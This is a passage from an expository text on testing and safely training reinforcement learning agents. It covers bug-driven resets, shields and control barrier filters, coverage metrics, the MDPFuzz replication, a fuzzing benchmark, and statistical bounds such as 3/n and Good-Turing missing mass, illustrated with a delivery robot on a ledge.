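A tester first has to know that a failure was avoidable, and finding that out can be as hard as finding the best policy. Eniser and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing pairs of states in which one is easier than the other, meaning that any solution to the harder state also works in the easier one. For example, a wide ledge is easier than a narrow one, so if a robot crosses the narrow ledge but falls off the wide one, it must be doing something wrong there. The test runs the policy several times from both states and reports a bug if the policy earns less in the easier state every time.

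Comparing the rewards a policy earns in two states catches inconsistent behaviour but can miss a policy that always fails. For example, a robot that brakes on every ledge falls off both ledges in the test, but it passes because it earns the same reward each time.

Eniser and colleagues generated 500 or 1,000 pairs for each task and ran the test 50 times during training. They added each bug to a collection, and added a state several times if it failed repeatedly, which made it a more likely starting point. Up to half of the training episodes began from states in this collection. They lowered that share when rewards fluctuated sharply, to protect performance on the ordinary task.

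Eniser and colleagues compared policies with similar rewards in six simulated tasks. Training on the bugs clearly reduced their number in two tasks, lunar landing and highway driving, and slightly reduced it in two grid worlds. Results were mixed for crossing a road junction and for a walking robot. High-reward policies also became slightly less common. They suspect that in difficult tasks the network forgets how to start normally while it trains on bugs, and they warn that it may overfit if there are only a few bugs.

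The bug counts come from the same pool of states that supplied the restarts. A policy with fewer bugs in that pool may still fail in similar states outside it. For example, after KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, new adversaries beat it with rings of a different shape.

### What resets cost

A reset can create a state that could never otherwise arise. A designer might place the robot on the ledge at a speed it could never have when arriving there. If the robot then falls, training may change a policy that would have been safe in every delivery. States from the agent's own archive avoid this problem if the simulator is accurate.

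Resets also change how often the agent encounters each situation, which matters when it cannot tell two situations apart. Suppose the robot's camera shows a shiny surface that, in service, is wet pavement 99% of the time and ice 1%. Braking earns a point on wet pavement and loses ten on ice, while coasting earns nothing on wet pavement and a point on ice.

| Average reward on a shiny surface | Brake | Coast |
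|---|---|---|
| In service, 1% ice | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| In training with resets, 50% ice | −4.5 | 0.5 |

With the resets, the robot learns to coast on every shiny surface, which is the wrong choice on nearly all of them. That might be acceptable if a fall is bad enough, but the designers should decide this when they set the penalty, not leave it to the number of resets.

Finally, resets take work to set up. Scherer had to modify an existing robot simulator before it could restore earlier states. On a real street, an engineer would have to carry the robot back to the ledge and attach a safety line. Scherer describes an alternative, Leave No Trace, in which a second policy learns to return the agent to its starting point. The agent explores only while this policy seems likely to succeed. The robot can't recover from a fall, so this method would also discourage it from finding out what braking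 does.

### Why safe exploration can leave the agent ignorant

*Safe exploration* aims to prevent harm during training, but an agent kept out of danger gathers no evidence about how to act in dangerous states.

Even a mild penalty can have this effect. The 2019 *Go-Explore* paper gives the example of a robot that searches a disaster area for survivors. If its designers also tell it to minimise damage to itself, it may learn not to search at all, because early exploration is much more likely to damage the robot than to find anyone. The same thing happened in Pitfall!, where many actions lose the player a few points and earlier algorithms learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

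A *constraint* sets a limit on harm instead of a price. The agent maximises its reward subject to

expected cost per episode ≤ d,

where the cost might be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Scherer discusses constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that builds such costs into each policy update. But this limits an average. If the ledge comes up in 1% of deliveries and the limit is one fall in 1,000, a robot that brakes on one ledge in ten meets the constraint. The agent also has to learn the costs somehow, and without other information it learns them by falling.

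Another option is to train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how dangerous each action is and blocks those that seem too risky. Gros and colleagues point out that such a critic can wrongly classify parts of the environment as unsafe. If it blocks coasting on the ledge by mistake, the robot never coasts there and so never produces the data that would correct the mistake.

### Shields and other action filters

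An *action filter* checks each action before the agent carries it out. A *shield* is a filter calculated from a formal model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_min(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where p_min(s′) is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ that any policy can achieve. The shield allows an action if its risk is no greater than a chosen threshold. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets it choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice. If every action exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield allows only those with the lowest risk.

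On the ledge, braking has a risk of 1 and coasting a risk of 0, so the shield blocks braking. The right tenth choice also has a risk of 0, because the robot can coast afterwards. The shield therefore still lets the robot make its deliveries, unlike a strong penalty for being on the ledge. But if coasting led to a fall 2% of the time and the threshold were 1%, the shield would block the right tenth choice, and the robot would never reach the ledge.

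The threshold applies to each decision separately. If a robot can choose between a safe action and one with a 1% risk of falling at ten points on a route, a threshold of 1% allows the risky action every time. A robot that takes it at all ten points falls in about 9.6% of episodes.

Pranger and Könighofer tested shields on a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, much like the ledge. The agent had a 10% chance of slipping in the direction a tile sloped. With shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, it kept its distance from the lava, earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

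This protection requires a model that includes the danger. If the model wrongly describes the ledge as dry, the shield allows braking there. Pranger and Könighofer's software writes the model automatically for their grid worlds, but in other environments someone has to supply it. The current method also works only for small state spaces.

*Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments* (Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler filter for a robot that maps an unfamiliar area. When a move would cause a collision, the filter substitutes the closest feasible move. It checks moves against the map the robot has built so far, so its protection depends on that map being correct.

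### What a policy learns behind a filter

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured what happens when engineers remove the filter after training. Their filter uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive when the agent is safe. In a simple navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, and the filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α · h.

With α = 1 per second, an agent two metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to two metres per second, but at half a metre it must slow to half a metre per second. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule.

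Some agents trained with the filter, some with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, and some with both. The table shows how often each reached its goal without a collision in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training method | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
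| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than an agent trained with no protection. It had never experienced a collision and had no reason to avoid one, since the filter corrected every dangerous proposal without penalizing the agent.

Adding the penalty solved most of this problem, because the agent could then learn which proposals were unsafe without carrying them out. In the tests without a filter, the agent trained with the penalty alone did almost as well as the agent trained with both, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be chance. The filter helped more clearly by preventing collisions during training. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances, the advantage of training with both grew, with 91.7% compared with 87.6%.

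The penalty is based on the designers' beliefs about danger, not on evidence from the environment. The delivery robot could learn from it, without ever falling, not to brake on the ledge. But if the designers wrongly believed that coasting was the dangerous action, the robot would learn not to coast just as readily.

Some researchers prefer to leave the filter on permanently. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but that this does not matter if the filter also stays on in deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trains a policy inside a filter and keeps the filter at deployment, so that training can focus on the task. This is a reasonable answer to the conflict, but safety on the ledge then depends on the filter, and testers need evidence that the filter works correctly on ice. The guarantee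 during training also assumes that episodes start in safe states, so engineers cannot simply combine it with resets to states from which harm is unavoidable.

### Letting the agent fail in simulation

In a simulator, designers can have the robot brake on the ledge as often as they want. Gros and colleagues call RARE "risk-confronting" because it restarts the agent in places where it currently fails. This produces evidence that constraints and filters tend to prevent designers from collecting, but only about the simulated environment.

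Yang and colleagues trained a policy in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it without a filter on a real humanoid robot. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed steps 30 centimetres high. When it ran a policy trained without the filter and penalty, the robot caught its feet on the steps and stumbled. These demonstrations show that the training can carry over to a real robot, but they do not provide a failure rate.

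Simulated danger could also be used to train a filter. Gros and colleagues suggest using the states RARE visits to learn a model of the regions that matter most for safety, then using that model to replace dangerous actions once the agent is in use. A filter learned from the delivery robot's falls on simulated ice could stop it from braking on real ice, but the robot's designers would still have to check that the simulated ice behaves like real ice.

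## Whether test coverage predicts the failures found

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by how much of a program's code the tests run. If no test runs a line, the tests provide no evidence about errors there. Engineers who test agents apply the same idea to regions of the state space instead of lines of code. The most careful comparisons so far give little support to the idea that tests with wider coverage find more failures, though many of these engineers hope they do.

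### Measuring coverage when states cannot be counted

The delivery robot has only 22 state-action pairs, so a tester can simply list the ones her tests include. With camera images or continuous speeds, she has to group states first. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, describe six measures that Shi and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2024. All six start from the range of states and actions that the agent met in training:

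- State boundary coverage shows whether the tests reach the edges of the range of states.
- k-multisection state coverage divides that range into k equal sections and gives the share of sections that the tests enter.
- Action boundary coverage and k-multisection action coverage do the same for actions.
- State-action coverage is the number of different state-action pairs in the tests, divided by the number possible.
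- Optimized state coverage divides the state variables into sections and gives the share of combinations that the tests include, for single variables, pairs or larger groups.

Measured coverage depends heavily on how many variables are counted together. Suppose the robot's state consists of its speed, its load and the grip of the surface, each divided into ten sections. Ten tests could put all three variables in their lowest section, then all three in the next, and so on. They would cover all 30 single sections, but only 10% of the 300 pairs and 1% of the 1,000 triples. Because grip always rises with speed in these tests, the robot is never tested moving fast on ice.

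Counting every combination soon becomes impractical. A test of BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, starts from a list of 15 numbers. If each number's range is divided into ten sections, there are 10,500 combinations of sections for pairs of numbers and 10^15 for all 15 numbers together.

Engineers can instead compress the state before they divide it. For a speech recognition network, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Cruiser*, reduced 2,048 internal values to the three directions in which they varied most, then split each direction into m equal intervals. Their basic state coverage is

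(cells that both tests and training visit) / (cells that training visits).

The same 100 recordings covered 26.1% of the cells with m = 10 and 5.5% with m = 100, so the percentage means little unless the engineer also reports the cell size. Guo and colleagues also describe methods that divide up a compressed representation that a network has learned, or that place driving scenarios on a two-dimensional map and measure the area the tests span.

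A *density model* needs no cells. It estimates how common each state is, so a tester can look for tests that pass through uncommon ones. Pang, Yuan and Wang used such a model in *MDPFuzz* (2021) to score the whole sequence of states in a test:

density = p(s_0) · Π p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t), multiplied over all steps t,

where p is the estimated density of a state or of two successive states. Each fraction reflects how likely the step from s_t to s_{t+1} is. If the estimates were exact for the delivery robot's random policy, ten right choices in a row would multiply the density by 1/1,024. A low density therefore marks an unusual test.

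### Approximate Pseudo-Coverage

Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a single figure for the states an agent visits in training, called Approximate Pseudo-Coverage. An engineer calculates it in four steps:

1. Run a batch of training episodes and store the states.
2. Lay the states out on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together.
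3. Draw a grid over the area that the points occupy, and mark each cell that contains at least one point.
4. Empty the store, repeat with the next batch, and add the newly marked cells to the earlier ones.

The measure is the fraction of grid cells that are marked. Kusari calls it a pseudo-coverage because a higher value is better but 100% does not mean training is complete.

Kusari also tried to raise coverage by choosing where episodes start. In cart-pole, each episode at first began from a new position and angle of the cart and pole. As training went on, more episodes began close to the start that had earned the highest reward. Over 50 runs, this raised average coverage after 1,000 episodes by 19.5% and average reward per episode by 42.3%. Both also rose in a highway driving task, although Kusari reports only one run of each method there.

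The reward comparison is hard to interpret. If the schedule in Kusari's algorithm applies once per episode, about 86% of episodes began near a high-scoring start by the end, and those starts may have been easier. The experiment also did not count failures on a common set of tests, so it provides no evidence that the coverage figure predicts failures.

A more basic problem is that the engineer draws the grid around the states the agent has visited. Suppose these states fill 80 of the grid's 100 cells. If the agent then makes one trip to a distant region, the grid might have to grow to 200 cells to include it, and coverage would drop from 80% to about 40%. An agent that never approaches the region would stay at 80%. Similarly, a delivery robot that always stops before the tenth choice can score close to 100%, because the grid has no cell for the ledge.

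The coverage figure can also rise without any new experience. t-SNE arranges each batch from scratch, so the same cell may represent different states in different batches, and an agent that repeats the same states could mark new cells.

Measures based on the training range share some of the first problem. If training never reached the ledge, a test set can achieve full basic state coverage without reaching it either. Du and colleagues address this with *k-step boundary coverage*, the share of cells up to k cells outside the training region that the tests enter. This helps with dangers close to states seen in training, but the denominator still leaves out regions further away.

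Sometimes an engineer can set the grid's limits in advance. In Kusari's version of cart-pole, an episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, which sets the limits for two of the four variables. But a fixed grid may include cells that no policy can reach, which keep the coverage figure below 100%.

### The replication of MDPFuzz

The most direct way to find out whether coverage helps is to run the same search for failures with and without it. MDPFuzz allows this comparison. It is a fuzz tester that keeps a pool of starting states and repeats three steps:

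1. Pick a state from the pool, with a preference for states where a small change in the start makes a large difference to the agent's total reward.
2. Change the state slightly and run the agent from there.
3. Record a crash if one occurs. Otherwise, add the new state to the pool if the agent earned less than it did from the old one, or if its sequence of states had a low density.

The last condition is coverage guidance, which Pang and colleagues tested on a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. After the first four hours, the search found hardly any new crashes without the guidance, but found 37 more in the next eight hours with it. The guided search also covered a larger part of the space of state sequences.

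In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) first reran the original program and found serious errors in it. In a task where several agents navigate together, the program stored the final state of each test instead of its starting state, so later tests began where earlier ones had ended and were very short. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of the attempted changes to a starting state had no effect. The only unguided version in the published code still calculated the densities without using them, which made it slower than necessary.

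After Mazouni and colleagues corrected these errors, the version without coverage guidance found more crashes in three of the four original tasks, the exception being CARLA, a driving simulator. They gave both versions the same amount of time, so the time spent calculating densities could explain part of the result.

They then reimplemented both versions from the published description, added three tasks, and gave each version 5,000 tests per task, so speed no longer mattered. The version without guidance still found at least as many failures as the guided version in all seven tasks, including 175% more in the aircraft task and 33% more in CARLA. Calculating densities also more than doubled the total running time in every task except CARLA, where the driving simulation itself is slow.

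Poor settings do not seem to explain the result. Mazouni and colleagues tried three thresholds for what counts as a low density and 20 combinations of the other two settings, and found no combination that made the guidance worthwhile. Most densities were either close to zero or extremely large, so the exact threshold made little difference.

This is good evidence against one density model, but Mazouni and colleagues say that extending the conclusion to coverage guidance in general would require more research.

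### A benchmark of five fuzzing methods

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzz testers with random testing. They ran each method for 12 hours in each of three environments and repeated this five times. The environments were BipedalWalker, CARLA and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill.

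The methods choose tests in different ways. CureFuzz prioritises unfamiliar scenarios, identified using random network distillation. G-Model uses a generative network to produce unusual starting states. SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if its sequence of states resembles earlier ones, with the aim of covering a wide range of states. QDFuzz searches for both failures and varied behaviour.

Some starting states make the task impossible, so Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more reliable policy succeeded from the same start. The table gives the average number of unique crashes, the number of tests and the crash rate per test.

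| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 in 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 in 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 in 2,377 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 in 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 in 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 in 1,909 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 in 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 in 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 in 2,217 (6.33%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 in 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 in 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 in 2,380 (7.92%) |
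| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 in 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 in 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 in 2,067 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 in 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 in 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 in 2,175 (9.02%) |

On BipedalWalker, random testing found 83 times as many crashes as SeqDivFuzz, mostly because it ran 60 times as many tests. SeqDivFuzz spends a lot of time comparing sequences, and it discards starting states so quickly that it ran out of them within eight hours. Its crash rate per test was only about a quarter lower than that of random testing, so the difference in total crashes is weak support for Kang and colleagues' suggestion that state coverage is a poor guide to crashes.

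Neither variety-seeking nor random testing had a consistently higher crash rate. SeqDivFuzz's rate was higher than random testing's on MountainCar but lower on CARLA, where its results varied greatly between runs. QDFuzz, which seeks both variety and failures, had three times the crash rate of random testing on BipedalWalker. The benchmark shows that a method can lose far more by running slowly than it gains by choosing its tests carefully, but it does not show that variety is useless.

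MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment, but this is weak evidence for coverage guidance because Kang and colleagues probably ran it without the density model, which provides that guidance. They say only that they used the "updated version" and cite the replication, whose software includes versions with and without guidance. They also describe the method as lightweight and driven by sensitivity to small changes, which fits the version without guidance. Its speed fits that version too. MDPFuzz ran 81% as many tests as random testing on BipedalWalker, and with the density model it would probably have run fewer than half as many as random testing.

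### Many crashes and few kinds of crash

The number of unique crashes can exaggerate how much a tester has learned. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path differs, so one weakness can produce thousands of them. They therefore also grouped similar crashes into clusters, once by starting state and once by the agent's behaviour. On MountainCar, every method produced two clusters of behaviour. The other two environments separate the methods better:

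| Method | BipedalWalker: clusters of starts, behaviour | CARLA: clusters of starts, behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0, 15.8 | 2.0, 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0, 13.0 | 4.0, 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0, 2.0 | 12.0, 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0, 2.0 | 10.0, 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0, 16.4 | 4.0, 4.2 |

In Kang and colleagues' results for BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes formed eight clusters by starting state but only two by behaviour. The low number of behaviour clusters may be partly because there were only 97 crashes to sort. In their discussion, Kang and colleagues nevertheless credit SeqDivFuzz with the most varied crash behaviour. Random testing, which had no guidance, found almost as many kinds of behaviour as QDFuzz.

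The order is very different on CARLA, where MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds of behaviour, while SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes but the second most kinds. A tester who wants to know how many ways an agent can fail might therefore prefer SeqDivFuzz to MDPFuzz there. The starting states that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, so each method missed many failures that the others found.

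Wider variety may also make crashes more useful for repairing the agent. Kang and colleagues trained the BipedalWalker agent further on each method's crashes, then ran all six methods again. Only training on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes found by every method, by 2% to 79.5%. But on a separate set of 1,000 random starts, the agent trained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes still failed 1.6% of the time. Training on MDPFuzz's crashes reduced the failure rate to 1.3%, a difference of about three failures, which could easily be chance.

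### Why coverage and failures can rise together

Some studies find that coverage correlates with the number of failures found, but this can happen even if coverage doesn't help in choosing tests. A larger set of random tests usually visits more cells and finds more failures, because it contains more tests. To separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the number of tests, an engineer has to compare sets of the same size, as Mazouni and colleagues did.

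Du and colleagues tested a speech recognition network on 10,000 altered copies of 100 recordings, made by adding noise or changing the speed, for example. They reported a strong correlation between sharing fewer internal cells with the original recording and having more transcription errors. But stronger noise could both change the internal states and cause errors, so the correlation doesn't show that seeking out new cells finds more errors than simply adding more noise.

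Another common experiment adds inputs that already cause errors to a test set and checks whether coverage rises. Guo and colleagues list nine such studies. If coverage rises, the measure responds to those inputs, but a tester needs evidence that raising coverage leads to errors she doesn't yet know about. Guo and colleagues link a dip in publications in 2021 to growing doubts about the reliability of coverage measures, and conclude that researchers still have no agreed way to evaluate them.

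Whether coverage guidance works may also depend on where the failures are. If they are close together, a tester who has found one should search nearby rather than spend time on unfamiliar regions. If they are scattered, or if the search keeps finding the same one, testing new regions becomes more valuable. The tester can't determine which case applies from a percentage calculated from visits alone.

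### What a coverage percentage can show

A coverage measure can reveal a gap in the tests. If the tests include 21 of the delivery robot's 22 state-action pairs and the missing one is braking on the ledge, the tester knows what to try next. A list of empty cells is more useful here than the percentage, which does not identify the missing pair. The list includes only cells that somebody has defined, so the tester must also check whether the grid covers every place the robot could go.

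A filled cell shows only that at least one test went there. One slow crossing of the ledge fills its cell, even if the robot would fall at a higher speed in the same cell. Smaller cells reduce this problem but require more tests. The coverage percentage also doesn't account for how often the robot will enter each cell in deployment, so the tester cannot convert it into a probability of failure. She needs statistical tools for that, such as an estimate of the missing mass or a search aimed directly at failures.

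A policy can fail many tests even when coverage is nearly complete. In Lunar Lander, one of the tasks in the replication, only the initial push on the spacecraft varied between tests. The push has two components, so Mazouni and colleagues could run the policy from 4 million evenly spaced starts, which left no sizeable gap in the range. The policy failed in roughly 0.5% of them, or about 20,000 landings.

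## What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a tester runs 300 ordinary deliveries and the robot never falls. If the tests meet a few conditions, she can be 95% confident that the robot falls in at most about 1% of deliveries. This bound depends only on the number of tests, not on their coverage. If she also records which situations the tests contained, she can estimate how often the robot will meet situations that no test included.

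### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a delivery ends in a fall, and suppose that each delivery is independent of the others. The probability that n deliveries all go well is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p rises. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One fall among the n deliveries raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

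The bound requires four things:

- The tests are a random sample of the deliveries the robot will make in service. Three hundred deliveries in July provide no evidence about ice.
- No test affects the next. If the robot's tyres wear down during testing, later deliveries are riskier than earlier ones. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, suggests restoring a program and its surroundings to exactly the same state before each test.
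- The policy stays the same. Suppose engineers retrain the robot after every fall and start counting again, but each new version still falls 1% of the time. Each version has a 5% chance of 299 clean deliveries in a row, so the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is about 64%.
- The tester recognises every failure. As Böhme points out, a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of failure that the testers' tools can detect.

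A tiny change in input can completely change what a program does. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that testers therefore have little basis for extrapolating from tested cases to untested ones, whereas engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points. Böhme replies that newer statistical methods do not require similar inputs to produce similar results. The 3/n bound does not require this either, only a random sample. It puts an upper limit on the failure rate but can never show that there are no failures.

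### How many miles a car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) is the classic use of the bound. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

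Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by then. The upper bound from that record is 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate.

Testing a fleet that does have accidents takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate to within 20%. The table gives the miles needed for this and two other goals, all at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

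| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries, and need other methods such as simulation and accelerated testing. The number of miles needed also depends on the required confidence. At the 50% level that the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a fleet with exactly the human death rate would have an even chance of passing.

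### What engineers knew before the tests

The probability that the robot is safe depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the tests as well as on the results, so a 95% confidence level is not a 95% probability of safety. Suppose the robot falls in either 0% or 1% of deliveries. The table shows how 299 clean deliveries change the probability that the rate is 1%.

| Probability that the robot falls 1% of the time, before the tests | After 299 clean deliveries |
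|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 31% |

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list about system safety, finds this reasoning more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's, because nobody would build a car without taking many precautions first. The question is then how much the clean miles add to the confidence those precautions already justify. Strong claims remain hard to prove, since the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence. The contributor also defends calculations that assume the car and its use will stay the same, because a claim that fails even under those ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic.

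### A separate bound for each region

The tester can also divide deliveries into regions and test each one separately. Let w_i be the share of deliveries in service that belong to region i, and let u_i be the upper bound on the failure rate there. If each delivery belongs to exactly one region, then

probability of a fall per delivery ≤ Σ w_i · u_i, summed over all regions i.

All the bounds have to hold at once, so the regions must share the allowed probability of error. Two regions with a 2.5% chance of error each give 95% confidence overall, because the probability that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum. For K regions with equal shares, the bound inside region i after n_i clean tests is approximately

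u_i = ln(K / 0.05) / n_i.

Only the ledge can make the delivery robot fall, so a single bound is enough. After 299 clean crossings, the tester can be 95% confident that the robot falls in at most 1% of crossings. The ledge comes up in 1% of deliveries, so the risk of a fall per delivery is at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, at the same confidence level. Untargeted testing would need about 29,900 deliveries to produce as many crossings.

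The 299 crossings are a hundredth as many tests, but they bound only the risk on the ledge. If all 29,900 ordinary deliveries were clean, they would bound the risk from all causes at 1 in 10,000.

If the robot could also fall elsewhere, the tester would need tests there too, and the advantage of targeted testing would disappear. She would need about 3,000 clean ordinary deliveries to bound the total risk at 1 in 1,000. If she bounded the risk separately for the ledge and for everything else, she would need about 400 crossings and 4,000 other deliveries, even with the best split. Dividing the same total number of clean tests among regions can never improve on the plain bound. No region gets more than the total, so each region's bound is at least as high as the plain one, and so is their weighted average. Targeted testing reduces the work only when engineers have other good reasons to trust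 the robot in the remaining regions.

### If the ledge is more common than expected

Separate bounds are more useful when conditions in service change. Suppose the company wins customers beyond the ledge, and one delivery in ten now crosses it. The 299 clean crossings still bound the failure rate there at 1%, so the tester only has to multiply again to find that the ledge now contributes at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, ten times the old figure. To bring that bound back to 1 in 10,000, she would need about 2,995 clean crossings in total.

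Suppose another tester ran 3,000 ordinary deliveries and did not record which ones crossed the ledge. His bound was 1 in 1,000 before the change. All of that risk could come from the ledge, so his bound after the change is 1 in 100. A change can multiply a bound from ordinary deliveries by as much as the largest ratio of new to old frequency for any situation. The concentrability coefficient is based on the same kind of ratio.

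The shares w_i are also estimates. If 100 of 10,000 recorded deliveries crossed the ledge, a 95% upper bound on its share is about 1.2%. A careful tester would use that figure and allow for the added chance that the bound is wrong. Importance weighting, the next method, applies a similar correction to each test instead of each region.

The formula works for any division into regions, so the tester has to justify hers separately. If she has run no tests in a region, the only safe value for u_i is 1, and the region's entire share counts towards the total risk. She therefore needs to know how often deliveries will involve situations she has not tested.

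### Estimating how much the tests have missed

Suppose she sorts each delivery into one cell according to its route and the weather. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next delivery falls in a cell not seen so far. If p_c is the probability of cell c, then

missing mass = Σ p_c, summed over all cells c that no test has entered.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives an example with four possible outcomes, a, b, c and d. If three samples are b, c and b, the missing mass is p(a) + p(d). The tester does not know these probabilities and may not know that a and d exist.

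The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and which also bears Alan Turing's name, needs neither. It is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of episodes and f₁ is the number of cells seen exactly once. If 10,000 episodes leave 40 cells seen exactly once, about 0.4% of future episodes should fall in unseen cells.

We can see why this works by setting aside each episode in turn and checking whether its cell appears among the others. If it does not, that episode would have been a discovery. This happens exactly when the cell appears once in the whole sample, so the n checks give f₁ discoveries.

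The algebra leads to the same conclusion. On average,

missing mass = Σ p_c · (1 − p_c)^n, and f₁ / n = Σ p_c · (1 − p_c)^(n−1),

with both sums over all cells. They differ by only one factor of 1 − p_c in each term, and the average difference is at most 1/n. The estimate is very slightly too high on average.

A single estimate can be further off. Rajaraman and colleagues show that its mean squared error is approximately

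(1/n) · [2f₂/n + (f₁/n) · (1 − f₁/n)],

where f₂ is the number of cells seen exactly twice, and both counts stand for their averages over repeated samples. If 20 cells appeared twice in the 10,000 episodes, the typical error is about 0.09 percentage points, so a missing mass of 0.3% or 0.5% would not be surprising. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. With the same number of episodes, an older bound that Rajaraman and colleagues quote allows an error of up to 79 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is no help here.

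### Residual risk in software testing

Böhme brought this estimate to fuzz testing after visiting a company whose fuzz tester helps certify medical devices. The certification rules did not specify how much testing was enough or how much risk was acceptable, and the company relied mostly on experience to decide when to stop.

His proposal, set out in more detail in *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), treats testing as a survey of species. An ecologist catches insects in a rainforest and uses the rare species in the sample to estimate how many others remain undiscovered. A software tester generates inputs and sorts them by what the program does with them, for example by the path it takes through the code.

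Böhme then uses f₁ / n to estimate an upper bound on *residual risk*, the probability that the next input causes a failure when no input has caused one so far. He counts a clean run and a failed run as different species even if they otherwise behave identically. If no test has failed, every failing species is still undiscovered, so the probability of a failure is part of the missing mass. For the 10,000 clean episodes, the estimated upper bound on the failure rate is 0.4%.

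This is an estimate of an upper bound, with no confidence level. Suppose the tester puts all ledge crossings in one cell and sees 299 clean ones. No cell appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the robot could still fall in 1% of crossings.

The estimate's accuracy on average does not help a tester whose run contained no falls. If the true rate were 1%, about 5% of such test runs would contain no falls, and the estimate would be too low in all of them. About 15% would contain exactly one fall, and the estimate would be too high, because both clean crossings and falls would have appeared. These errors cancel on average, but she knows hers is one of the runs in which the estimate is too low.

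The same counts can help her decide whether to continue. Böhme estimates the number of unseen cells as f₁² / (2f₂), which is 40 in this example, and uses it to predict how the missing mass will fall. Another 10,000 episodes should reduce it from 0.4% to about 0.15%. The prediction assumes that the unseen cells are about equally likely, so it is too low over long periods if some are much rarer than others.

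### What each figure adds

For the same 10,000 clean episodes, the 3/n bound limits the failure rate to 0.03% at 95% confidence, well below Böhme's 0.4%. 3/n is therefore the better choice for a tester who only wants to bound the failure rate. Böhme's figure is lower only when fewer than three cells appear exactly once, and its lack of a confidence level matters most in those cases.

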